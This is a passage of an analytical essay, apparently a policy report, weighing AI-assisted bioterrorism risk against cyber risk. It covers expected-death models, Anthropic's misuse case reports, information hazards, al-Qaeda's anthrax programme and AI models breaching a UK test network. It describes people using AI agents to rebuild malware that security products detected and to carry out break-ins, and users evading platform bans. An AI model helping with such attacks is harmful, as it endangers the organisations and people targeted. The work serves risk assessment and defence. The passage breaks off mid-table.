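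On these assumptions, about 89,000 people could succeed today, and 981,000 could with AI coaching. Very few of them would want to, so the chance of an attack currently comes to roughly 1% a year.

The fifth number is the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic, which Righetti defines as more than 10,000 deaths. He puts it at about 20%, based on a 40% chance that any known virus could start one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right virus and an 80% chance that it then takes hold. The sixth number is the average death toll of such an epidemic, which he estimates at 2.5 million.

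The estimates given earlier, 2,000 expected deaths a year now and 14,000 with AI coaching, come from simulations that draw each input from a range, so multiplying the central figures gives somewhat different totals.

In this model, biologists with doctorates are currently the largest source of risk, although science graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. Graduates become the larger source only when AI coaching raises their success rate to 11%. The model therefore supports treating amateurs helped by AI as a possible future risk, but the more typical attacker at present would be a rogue specialist.

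The test for that future is whether a trial shows that AI enables an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. The 2025 trial was shorter and simpler, and the chatbot group did slightly worse than the internet group. But at the upper end of the trial's uncertainty range for the main result, the chatbot group's rate would be about 17%, compared with 6.6% for the internet group. This evidence makes a gain of ten percentage points unlikely, but the trial was too small to exclude it.

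The number of people who would attempt a biological attack is among the least certain figures. Righetti judged that about two science graduates in 30 years might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been available, which gives 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Attempts to assassinate American presidents are nearly ten times as common, and his figure of 0.03 lies between the two rates.

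If Kaufman is right about future attackers, this number is too low. If it rose to one per million science graduates, about 33 times the original figure, and nothing else changed, expected deaths would still be below 33,000 a year. If a tenth of graduates could also make the virus, expected deaths would pass 100,000 a year. The effects of ability and intent multiply, so a technology that made an attack both easier and more tempting would do far more damage than either change alone.

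Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates of expected deaths per year. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Source of estimate | Now | With AI coaching, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The author | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| The six experts | 5,000 (58 to 237,000) | 7,000 (500 to 550,000) |
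| All eleven reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The middle estimates look close, but the top of each range is at least 200 times the bottom. The experts also saw a smaller role for AI. Their middle estimate rises by less than 50% with AI coaching, while the author's rises sevenfold. The superforecasters differed from the author mainly on motive, and thought people in every group were somewhat more likely to try.

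Agreement between the groups is weak confirmation, because the reviewers had read the author's reasoning before they answered. One of the six experts was Casagrande, whose test tubes had helped alarm the White House two years earlier. The estimate is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. Quoting the 14,000 deaths without the range would make it sound far more certain than it is.

### What AI companies have seen people do

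Until September 2026, no company had published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons, as far as Anthropic knows. Its report describes five cases:

- Virologists sought help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. They were civilians, but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests.
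- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.
- A customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour.
- A researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to study and redesign animal venoms, with painkillers as the stated goal.
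- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Unlike the man in the virus story, these people were working scientists, most of them with links to a state. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, so some may not have been misusing AI. The company banned them partly for evading its ban on users in certain regions. It says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude's help. The cases do support concern about skilled people in state-backed laboratories, whom the standard example leaves out.

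There is much more evidence for cyber misuse than for the bioterrorism scenario, and the intent is plainer. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out those with too little detail to classify. Two-thirds of the users had sought help with writing malicious software. Fifty-four used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network, and they tended to be among the most dangerous.

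The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Their risk score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Individual cases show that AI-assisted cyberattacks happen and what AI can add to them, without relying on a model with six uncertain numbers. Anthropic describes a group of hackers, probably working for the Russian state, who used AI agents to rebuild their malicious software whenever security products detected it. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

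### Why the number of cases does not settle the matter

The ratio of 832 cyber accounts to five biological cases doesn't measure how much more common cyber misuse is, because Anthropic chose the five cases as illustrations and the 832 accounts for their detail. A hacker's purpose is often clear from the request, but a request that could help someone make a weapon can look the same as one that could help make a vaccine. Anthropic's filters also stop some biological requests before they develop into a case. These biases probably hide more biological misuse than cyber misuse, but they can't explain such a large difference in the evidence.

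Even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't measure how much harm they did. An epidemic could kill millions of people, yet it would count as one incident, the same as a computer break-in that killed nobody. We also can't work out how many people the worst cyberattack could kill by counting ordinary ones.

A lack of biological attacks is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Suppose AI had already raised the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic to 1% a year. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in four years would still be about 96%. At the 0.15% a year that Righetti estimates for the present, it would be above 99%. At either rate, we would very likely have seen no such epidemic since chatbots became popular.

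Dollar values allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of harm. Righetti values each life at about $8.75 million, a figure the American government uses, so the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his AI scenario amount to about $100 billion in harm. To match that, AI-assisted hacking would have to cause about $100 billion in additional damage every year. But the biological figure applies only if AI systems reach a level of ability that the 2025 trial did not find, while some of the cyber damage has already happened.

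Claims about cyber misuse are easier to check because cyberattacks are frequent. If someone says that AI is making hackers more dangerous, researchers can compare this year's cases with last year's. A claim that AI has doubled the risk of a man-made epidemic could stay untested for decades, so people who cite bioterrorism have to rely on trials, models and expert judgement, and the experts disagree widely.

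## Do public examples influence what would-be attackers try?

Publicity could change the number of people who would attempt a biological attack, which is one of the least certain figures in Righetti's estimate. A warning about viruses might persuade someone who was planning a shooting to try using a virus instead, even though the warning doesn't make a virus easier to build.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, supplied most of the vocabulary for this problem. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. An exaggerated warning falls outside the definition, although it could inspire an attacker just as well. Four of Bostrom's types matter here:

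- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at an idea or data that people could already find.
- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of telling, because a vivid account can stir up states of mind that a dry one would not.

Bostrom explains the attention hazard by considering an attacker who wants to do a great deal of harm and has to work out which of countless methods is best. Defenders who talk mostly about one method have done part of that work for him. In Bostrom's example, if a society concentrates on defending itself against viral attacks, an enemy may conclude that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals.

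This reasoning applies to an attacker who is still looking for a method. One who has already chosen a rifle may ignore the warning. Bostrom catalogued the hazards without trying to estimate how common or serious they are, so his paper gives a reason to look for the effect but no evidence of its size.

Crawford and colleagues apply the same thinking to biology. They sort cases by what spreads (an idea, or the details of carrying it out) and by who receives it (a malicious person or a careless one). The story of a lone terrorist using a virus, as company leaders usually tell it, spreads an idea without details. Crawford and colleagues worry about ideas because biosecurity researchers probably outnumber bioterrorists and are often better educated or more creative, so the researchers are likely to think of attacks that bioterrorists would not. Information can also spread through a go-between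 whose job rewards passing it on.

The real examples of imitation that Crawford and colleagues give involve careless people. In 1997 a rabbit disease began to spread through New Zealand after the government had refused to approve it for pest control. Australia was already using it, and the authorities believe that New Zealand farmers smuggled it in and released it. A biohacker also injected himself with something meant to build muscle, and probably encouraged others to take similar risks. Their only example of a terrorist taking an idea from a researcher's warning is invented.

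### Giving the idea, making it seem achievable, and promising fame

Publicity could influence a would-be attacker by giving him the idea, making it seem achievable or leading him to expect fame. These effects are easy to confuse, and the virus story probably doesn't produce them equally.

COVID-19 taught far more people that a virus can kill millions than any warning about AI could. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) quotes al-Qaeda's commentary on the pandemic, which described major economies in ruins and armies "pinned down by an invisible enemy".

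Public examples may affect whether an attack seems achievable. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, can make others more likely to try to copy it. The message in the AI version of the virus story is that an amateur may soon be able to do what only experts could do before. This is weaker encouragement than a demonstration because it is only a prediction.

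Releasing a virus is a poor way to become famous. A gunman can expect his name in the news within hours, but an outbreak might look natural for weeks, and whoever caused it would have to claim responsibility and be believed. Bostrom has a separate term, "template hazard", for the danger that people model themselves on a bad example. This seems to apply more to killers whose names and faces are known than to an imaginary virus-maker.

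In a February 2009 speech on the television channel al-Jazira, a Kuwaiti named Abdallah al-Nafisi combined all three appeals to promote an anthrax attack on the White House. He reportedly said there was "no need for airplanes, conspiracies, timings" because one courageous person could do it, and that a celebration would follow. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, written by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna and published by the Combating Terrorism Center, recounts the speech but does not report that anyone acted on it.

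### The al-Zawahiri memo

The best historical evidence that warnings can influence terrorists is a message dated April 15, 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Usama bin Ladin's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found documents from al-Qaeda's weapons programme on computers he bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion. The seller claimed the computers came from Atif's office. Cullison later published the message, and the Combating Terrorism Center article reproduces much of it.

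Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but that al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials. He considered them as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against, and he thought the fastest and cheapest way to proceed was to find a specialist.

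This is almost exactly what Bostrom means by an attention hazard. The information was public and decades old, and by al-Zawahiri's account, al-Qaeda noticed it because its enemy was worried.

Within weeks, in May 1999, al-Zawahiri and Atif started a programme called "Yogurt" with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They used a Pakistani microbiologist, Rauf Ahmed, who wrote to al-Zawahiri that he had failed to obtain a harmful strain of anthrax or any vaccine, and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army with a bachelor's degree from California, took over. He worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it, and Malaysia arrested him that December.

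Accounts conflict on how far al-Qaeda's anthrax project got. Harmouch writes that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. A Belfer Center report describes the project as sophisticated and says that al-Zawahiri ran it personally. An American government commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was further along than intelligence agencies had first thought. But Ahmed's own letters contradict the claim that he had a harmful strain, and Pita and Gunaratna say only that Sufaat could possibly have got one. None of these accounts shows that al-Qaeda produced a usable weapon, and a budget of a few thousand dollars is hard to reconcile with a sophisticated programme. Anthrax also doesn't spread from person to person, so even a working weapon would not have started an epidemic.

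### How much the memo proves

Al-Qaeda's desire for weapons of mass destruction did not come from warnings. *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (Wesley, 2005) describes an attempt to buy uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994, more than five years before the memo. A defector testified that he had arranged a price of $1.5 million. In 1998, Bin Ladin declared that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty.

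According to Wesley, al-Qaeda seems to have been preoccupied with getting a nuclear deterrent until around 1999, when it set up its biological programme. The timing fits the memo, since a warning that steers a group from one weapon to another would be an attention hazard. It also fits a simpler explanation, that al-Qaeda may have wanted a substitute because its nuclear effort was stagnating and sellers had apparently cheated it more than once. The Belfer Center report explains the anthrax project this way.

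It is also unclear which warnings al-Zawahiri meant. In November 1997 William Cohen, the American defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same quantity of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Pita and Gunaratna think this was "possibly" the warning, and mention an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the sugar was found in Afghanistan. George Tenet, the director of the CIA at the time, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If Tenet was right, a real attack influenced al-Qaeda more than any speech did. But both explanations could be true, since an attack like Aum's gives officials a reason to issue warnings.

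Al-Zawahiri was arguing for a programme he wanted, which may have biased his account. But he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to give his enemies the credit.

How much harm the warnings did depends on why the programme failed. If it failed because the work was difficult, the warnings misled al-Qaeda about how easy the weapons were to make and led it to waste effort. If the invasion stopped a programme that was close to succeeding, as Harmouch believes, the warnings were more dangerous than the outcome suggests. Ahmed's letters support the first explanation, at least up to 2000.

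The memo is therefore good evidence that public warnings can steer an organised group towards a type of weapon, but weak evidence that this leads to more deaths. It is less relevant to lone attackers, who have no committee to compare weapons and may choose a method for reasons largely unrelated to how many people it could kill.

### What people copy

Imitation is easier to see after real attacks than after warnings. *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents*, a 2026 review, reports that the anthrax letters of 2001 set off a large wave of copycat crimes and pranks that overwhelmed testing laboratories, but it gives no count. *Fear of Bioterrorism and Implications for Public Health Preparedness* (Dworkin, Ma and Golash, 2003) gives figures for Illinois, where public health laboratories received 1,496 environmental samples after the first cases on the East Coast. None contained anthrax.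 The count does not separate hoaxes from honest mistakes, so it is a better measure of fear than of imitation.

Deadly imitators were much rarer. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, about one a year. The anthrax letters are the only incident on the list in which anyone died, even though it covers the 13 years after them. The letters, the most famous biological attack in American history, led to many false alarms and pranks, but imitators seem to have copied only the part that took no skill.

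Vehicle attacks and mass shootings are more worrying comparisons, because they appear to spread from one attacker to the next. Bergen lists three American vehicle attacks: an Islamic State supporter killed eight people in Manhattan in 2017, a right-wing extremist killed a protester in Charlottesville the same year, and another Islamic State supporter killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. Attackers with different ideologies used the same method, which suggests that attackers learn from events outside their own movement. But anyone who can drive can use this method, so each of the three might have chosen it without having heard of earlier attacks.

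It is also hard to separate imitation from convenience in mass shootings. The man who killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016 took his inspiration from the Islamic State, but he also lived in a country where semi-automatic weapons are easy to buy. To separate the two influences, researchers would need more than a list of similar attacks. They would have to show that attacks become more common after heavy coverage than after light coverage, or that attackers copy details that have no practical use.

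Even if imitation explains much of this violence, the attackers were copying real events with methods that need little training. An attack by a lone terrorist using a virus has never happened and would require a great deal of skill. The rate at which one shooting leads to another is therefore a poor guide to how often stories about such an attack would lead someone to attempt it.

Cyberterrorism offers a closer comparison, because officials warned about it for years before any such attack had happened. In 2009 President Obama said that al-Qaeda and other groups had spoken of wanting to unleash a cyberattack on the United States. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, three British security researchers, point out in CTC Sentinel (2026) that nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. While leaders were giving these warnings, terrorists were turning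 to knives and vehicles. This is only one case, and some groups may have tried and failed unnoticed, but it shows that years of prominent warnings do not necessarily lead to the attack they describe.

### Ricin and the value of a bad idea

Some plotters keep returning to ricin, a well-known weapon, and they usually fail. Ricin is a poison rather than a germ, and it doesn't spread between people. Bergen describes three plots, none of which led to the use of a ricin weapon. Kamel Bourgass, a militant with links to al-Qaeda, tried to make ricin in Britain in 2003, and an Islamic State supporter tried in Cologne in 2018. In 2025 the Indian authorities arrested a doctor with links to the Islamic State's Afghan branch who was carrying material suitable for making it. A state intelligence service almost certainly carried out the famous successful attack, the 1978 murder of the Bulgarian defector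 Georgi Markov in London.

Part of the explanation may be that plotters learn from one another's bad advice. Pita and Gunaratna examined jihadist manuals on the internet and found almost nothing on biological agents. The manuals concentrated on toxic chemicals and on useless procedures for making a few toxins, mainly ricin and one other. Someone who searches for an exotic weapon finds ricin because earlier extremists wrote about it, whether or not it worked for them.

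Something similar happened with chlorine in Iraq. In late 2006 and 2007, al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch added it to a series of bombs. A CIA officer who ran operations against the network told Bergen that the blasts, not the chlorine, were killing people. The Islamic State, which grew out of the same group, later used chlorine devices dozens of times.

A frightening stereotype can protect people if it draws attackers away from methods that work. Someone who spends months trying to make ricin has less time to plan a shooting, and buying unusual materials gives the police more chances to notice him. This effect is probably weaker than the evidence suggests, because the cases that become public are mostly those in which the police made an arrest. The protection also lasts only while the method keeps failing. If AI systems made it much easier for amateurs to produce a virus, the same stereotype would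 start drawing attackers toward a method that works.

### Why most attackers stay with familiar methods

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 paper by Byman and Subrahmanian for CSIS, a research centre in Washington, explains why terrorists seldom experiment. A failed attack embarrasses a group, wastes scarce money and can expose its members. Testing a new weapon also gives police and intelligence services more time to detect the plot. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

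Glazzard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what makes a technology attractive to a terrorist. They combine two earlier checklists, which list a total of 19 characteristics, and reduce these to three: what the technology can do, how easy it is to get and use, and what effect it has on victims and audiences. An easily available chatbot does not make a biological weapon easy to get. Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested either checklist against real decisions.

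These findings are evidence against the idea that a typical terrorist will adopt whatever methods officials are currently worried about, but they are less reassuring about rare exceptions. If one attacker in a hundred switched from a gun to a pathogen, guns and bombs could still account for more than 80% of attacks, and the change would hardly show in the statistics.

Besides doomsday cults, CSIS points to "nihilistic violent extremists", the FBI's term for people who act mainly out of hatred of society and want to bring about its collapse. They have less reason than al-Qaeda to reject a virus as a weapon, and no leadership to tell them that it is a waste of time. The attention hazard mainly concerns these people, whom research on terrorist organisations covers least.

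The CSIS paper also notes that terrorist groups usually adopt technologies that are already widespread or that states and companies have shown to work. By that reasoning, one successful attack by an amateur using a chatbot would do far more to encourage similar attempts than all the earlier warnings.

### Evidence about people who use AI

Attackers have used AI in several documented cases, mostly for familiar kinds of violence. Bergen reports that Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and Islamic State members had come to train them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. In India, a charge sheet from May 2026 reportedly accuses a man with links to al-Qaeda of using YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. In Britain, Jaswant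 Singh Chail talked to a chatbot "girlfriend" about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth before he was arrested at Windsor Castle, armed with a crossbow, on Christmas Day 2021.

None of these cases gives direct evidence that warnings about AI and viruses influence AI users. They don't show what the attackers had heard, or whether they had considered a pathogen and rejected it. There is also little research on the subject. Glazzard and colleagues cite a systematic review that found 28 studies of AI and terrorism, only one of which discussed how easier access to information benefits terrorists, and only in passing. Knowledge is also changing quickly. In May 2026, Glazzard and colleagues cited an expert's observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, and Juelich's interviews were published in July.

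### A worked example

Nobody has measured the effect, so we can only work out how large it would have to be. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a mass killing, and publicity leads one of them to try to use a pathogen. If that attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, it adds an average of 1,000 deaths a year.

Strictly, we should subtract the people this attacker would otherwise have killed. If he would have shot ten people, the net increase is 990 expected deaths. The correction becomes important when a pathogen attack is very unlikely to succeed. If the chance of success is 1 in 100,000, the attempt carries ten expected deaths, the same as the shooting. If the chance is lower, the publicity saves lives on average by steering him to a less effective weapon, as it may have done with ricin.

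Now suppose that biological attacks already carried 10,000 expected deaths a year. Publicity that adds 1,000 would have to win defences that save 1,000 lives a year to break even, which is 10% of the existing toll. Anything above 10% would be a net gain. (If the defences worked equally well against the additional attacker, a cut of about 9% would be enough.)

The table changes one assumption at a time and ignores the small correction for shootings.

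| Assumption | Expected deaths added each year | Cut in existing deaths needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1,000 | 10% |
| Publicity moves one attacker every ten years | 100 | 1% |
| Publicity moves ten attackers a year | 10,000 | 100% |
| The new attacker is a tenth as likely to succeed, but others are not | 100 | 1% |
| The existing toll is 2,000 deaths a year, Righetti's estimate for the present | 1,000 | 50% |
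| Every biological attack, old or new, is ten times as deadly | 10,000 | 10% |

In the last row, attacks are ten times as deadly, but the break-even point stays the same because the existing toll and the added toll both rise tenfold. In the original figures, each attempt carries 1,000 expected deaths, so a toll of 10,000 a year implies ten attempts, and publicity adds one more. The cut needed to break even is the percentage by which publicity increases attempts, adjusted for how skilled the new attackers are relative to the existing ones.

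Telling the virus story does more harm than good if it increases serious attempts by a larger percentage than it reduces deaths. The size of the worst case, which people on both sides of the dispute emphasise, determines how much is at stake but not whether the harm outweighs the good. The same is true when comparing the virus story with a cyber story. The virus story puts more lives at risk, but it may also save more if it leads to defences against epidemics.

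The invented figures probably understate the harm from publicity in one respect. They assume ten attempts a year, far above the historical rate of about one bioterrorism incident a year, and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* notes that many recorded incidents were hoaxes or threats. If there were only one serious attempt a year and publicity added another of the same quality, attempts would double, and defences would have to prevent half of all deaths to bring the toll back to its original level. But if publicity prompted only one extra attempt every hundred years, attempts would rise by 1%, and even modest defences could make up for that.

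The benefits need the same scrutiny. If new defences cut deaths by 20%, but the government would probably have funded most of them anyway and a quarter of the reduction is due to publicity, the story accounts for a 5% reduction. That is less than the 10% in the original example. However, a vaccine programme or disease surveillance system may protect people for decades after the news coverage that helped get it funded. It would also help against natural outbreaks, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

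### Does one more mention matter?

A speaker might accept all this and still object that one more speech changes nothing, because everyone has already heard the virus story. We can use the invented figures to gauge how strong this objection is. If 10,000 public mentions a year together influence one attacker, each mention adds a tenth of an expected death on average. An extra mention probably adds less, because most of the people it reaches already know the story.

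Bostrom anticipated the objection and argues that further discussion can still do harm after an idea becomes public. Discussion makes the idea more salient, and the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how much can be done with it. Al-Zawahiri's memo supports this reply. He wrote that the enemy drew al-Qaeda's attention to these weapons by repeatedly expressing concern about them. By his account, the warnings had an effect together, even though each additional one made little difference.

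The objection also weakens the case for speaking. If attackers learn nothing new from another mention, officials probably don't either, so it adds little protection. Much also depends on the audience, since a closed briefing for legislators reaches people who can pay for defences and very few who would consider an attack, while a popular video reaches far more potential attackers for each person who can fund defences. But Bostrom warns that a conspicuous effort to suppress the subject could backfire, because an enemy who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable.

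The objection is more convincing for the general idea that a virus can kill millions, which the whole world learned from COVID-19, than for the claim that an amateur could now make such a virus, because that claim becomes news again with each more capable AI model. Al-Zawahiri could have read about germ warfare at any time in the previous fifty years, but by his own account he took notice when his enemies kept saying how simple it was.

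## Are cyberattacks less catastrophic for humanity than engineered pandemics?

Replacing the virus story with a cyber story makes warnings safer only if the worst cyberattack would harm humanity less than the worst engineered pandemic. History fits that assumption, since pandemics have killed tens of millions of people and cyberattacks have mostly cost money. But no terrorist has started a pandemic, and hackers have rarely tried to kill anyone, so how each kind of harm spreads and how people can stop it are better guides to the worst cases than past damage.

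### What pandemics and cyberattacks have cost

The World Health Organization estimates that nearly 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021 because of COVID-19. Estimates for the whole pandemic are higher, including the 30 million that Greenblatt uses. In early 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the lost output to exceed $12 trillion by 2024, so the pandemic also cost far more than any cyberattack has. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 50 million people by a common estimate, when the world had fewer than two billion people.

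Two of the most damaging computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, struck in 2017. WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. Estimates of the damage range from $4 billion to $8 billion. British hospitals and clinics cancelled about 19,000 appointments, but *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found no increase in deaths, which it described as a crude measure of harm to patients. Six weeks after WannaCry, Russian military hackers released NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion.

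Cyberattacks on hospitals kill people. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) matched ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files until it pays, with records from Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about three in 100 to four in 100. The study estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The full toll must be higher, because the study left out patients with other insurance. But even if the toll were ten times the estimate, ransomware would have killed fewer people in those six years than COVID-19 did in an average hour of 2021.

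The largest recent loss from a cyberattack involved no deaths. In late October 2026 hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI and the Secret Service blamed North Korea (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). At one point the thieves drained five of the exchange's digital wallets in four minutes (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). Binance said it had used company funds to buy tokens and was covering the losses (The New Indian Express, *FBI accuses North Korea of stealing over $6 billion*, 2026). Theft also moves wealth instead of destroying it, although American agencies warn that North Korea spends such money on its weapons programmes.

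In 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupted business worldwide. It estimated a loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity. The top of that range is higher than the IMF's figure for COVID-19, so the worst cyberattack might cost as much money as a pandemic. However, Lloyd's estimated only lost output and did not count deaths.

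### How the harm spreads, kills and ends

Computer worms can spread much faster than diseases, and WannaCry reached most of the world within a day. But a worm can infect only machines that have the flaw it exploits, and owners can switch those machines off. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and delaying surgeries, yet Microsoft put that at less than 1% of all Windows machines. By contrast, almost nobody may be immune to a new virus, and people can't isolate themselves for long because they need food and care.

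A virus kills people directly, while a cyberattack usually kills by disrupting something they depend on, such as an ambulance service or a water pump. That gives other people a chance to step in. When a hospital's computers fail, nurses go back to paper and ambulances take new patients elsewhere. These substitutes are slower and some patients die, as the Medicare study found, but deaths in one hospital don't cause more deaths in the next, as they might with an infection.

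Engineers can also repair most of the damage from a cyberattack, whereas deaths in a pandemic are irreversible. The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all of its computer network to NotPetya and reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Recovery can take longer when an organisation is less well prepared. The criminals who attacked Ireland's health service in 2021 handed over the decryption key for free within a week, but the service still needed about four months to restore its servers. Some cyber damage is permanent, since nobody can make stolen medical records secret again.

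Attackers usually have more control over a cyberattack than over an engineered pandemic, but they can lose it. The hackers behind NotPetya aimed at Ukraine and also hit an American drug company, a Danish shipping line and Russian firms. WannaCry had an accidental off switch. The program kept checking for a web address that nobody owned, and a security researcher halted most of the spread within hours by registering it. Nobody, including the person who released it, could switch off or recall an engineered virus once people were carrying it.

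Whether attackers can control a weapon also affects who uses it. An uncontrollable virus deters most terrorists, but hackers who can choose a target and negotiate a price have reasons to attack often and to limit the damage. Thieves, for example, need a working financial system to spend what they steal. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicts that AI will increase the speed and scale at which hostile actors operate but says it is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. If that is right, AI will lead to many more thefts and break-ins before it leads to an attempt at mass killing by computer.

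### Can AI fix what it helps to break?

An AI system that finds a flaw in a program can often help fix it, and a company can then copy the repaired software to millions of machines at almost no cost. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, published by the online journal Just Security, argues that because AI can help fix the flaws it finds, cyber risk is unusually well suited to a strategy of giving defenders a powerful model before attackers get one. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

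*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand such fixes in a month.

A patch protects only the people who install it. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft had issued a patch that blocked it. Just Security reports that organisations still take weeks or months to apply patches, while AI may cut the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it to minutes or hours. Schools, hospitals and utilities often run old systems for which no patch exists. This mattered less in the past because attackers exploited only 5% or 6% of known flaws. Turning a flaw into a working attack took scarce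 expert time, and AI now supplies some of that expertise.

Defence is also harder to automate than attack. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, explained why in a blog post covered in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's program gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and AI systems use that kind of feedback well. Defenders get no such signal, and a mistaken repair on a live network can shut a company down as effectively as an attack, so a person has to approve each step.

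Events in late 2026 fit Chismon's account. In September, officials had seen record numbers of patches without a comparable rise in attacks. By November 24, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers used was new. AI had sped up finding flaws and writing patches, but it had not made organisations install them any faster.

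Biology has a much weaker equivalent. AI may help researchers design a vaccine or a drug, but nobody can send an update to the human immune system. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so an AI system that designed it instantly would have saved at most two days. No Western country approved a thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine until almost eleven months later, because companies had to test their vaccines on tens of thousands of people and build up production.

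Delivering the vaccines took even longer. About 70% of the excess deaths that the World Health Organization estimated for 2020 and 2021 came in 2021, when vaccines already existed. Imperial College London researchers estimated that vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use, but rich countries got them first, and many people who could have had one refused. AI would have to speed up trials, manufacturing and distribution before vaccines could protect people nearly as quickly as patches protect software.

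Some biological defences work without anyone knowing which virus is coming. A commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a forum post, mentions air filtering and monitoring sewage for new diseases. The commenter thinks defenders will probably win in most of cybersecurity, but that nobody knows whether the same is true in biology. Another commenter suggests steering AI towards monitoring and other defensive uses instead of speeding up all of biology equally. Measures such as air filtering and sewage monitoring are the closest equivalent to securing a network in advance, but they need physical equipment, including filters that somebody has to buy and maintain in every building that needs them.

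### What AI systems can now do to a network

The clearest measurement of AI's current ability to carry out cyberattacks comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak path planted by its designers, so the models had to find a route without human help.

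AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months on the network, and the NCSC reviewed its design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The three models it tested performed very differently:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
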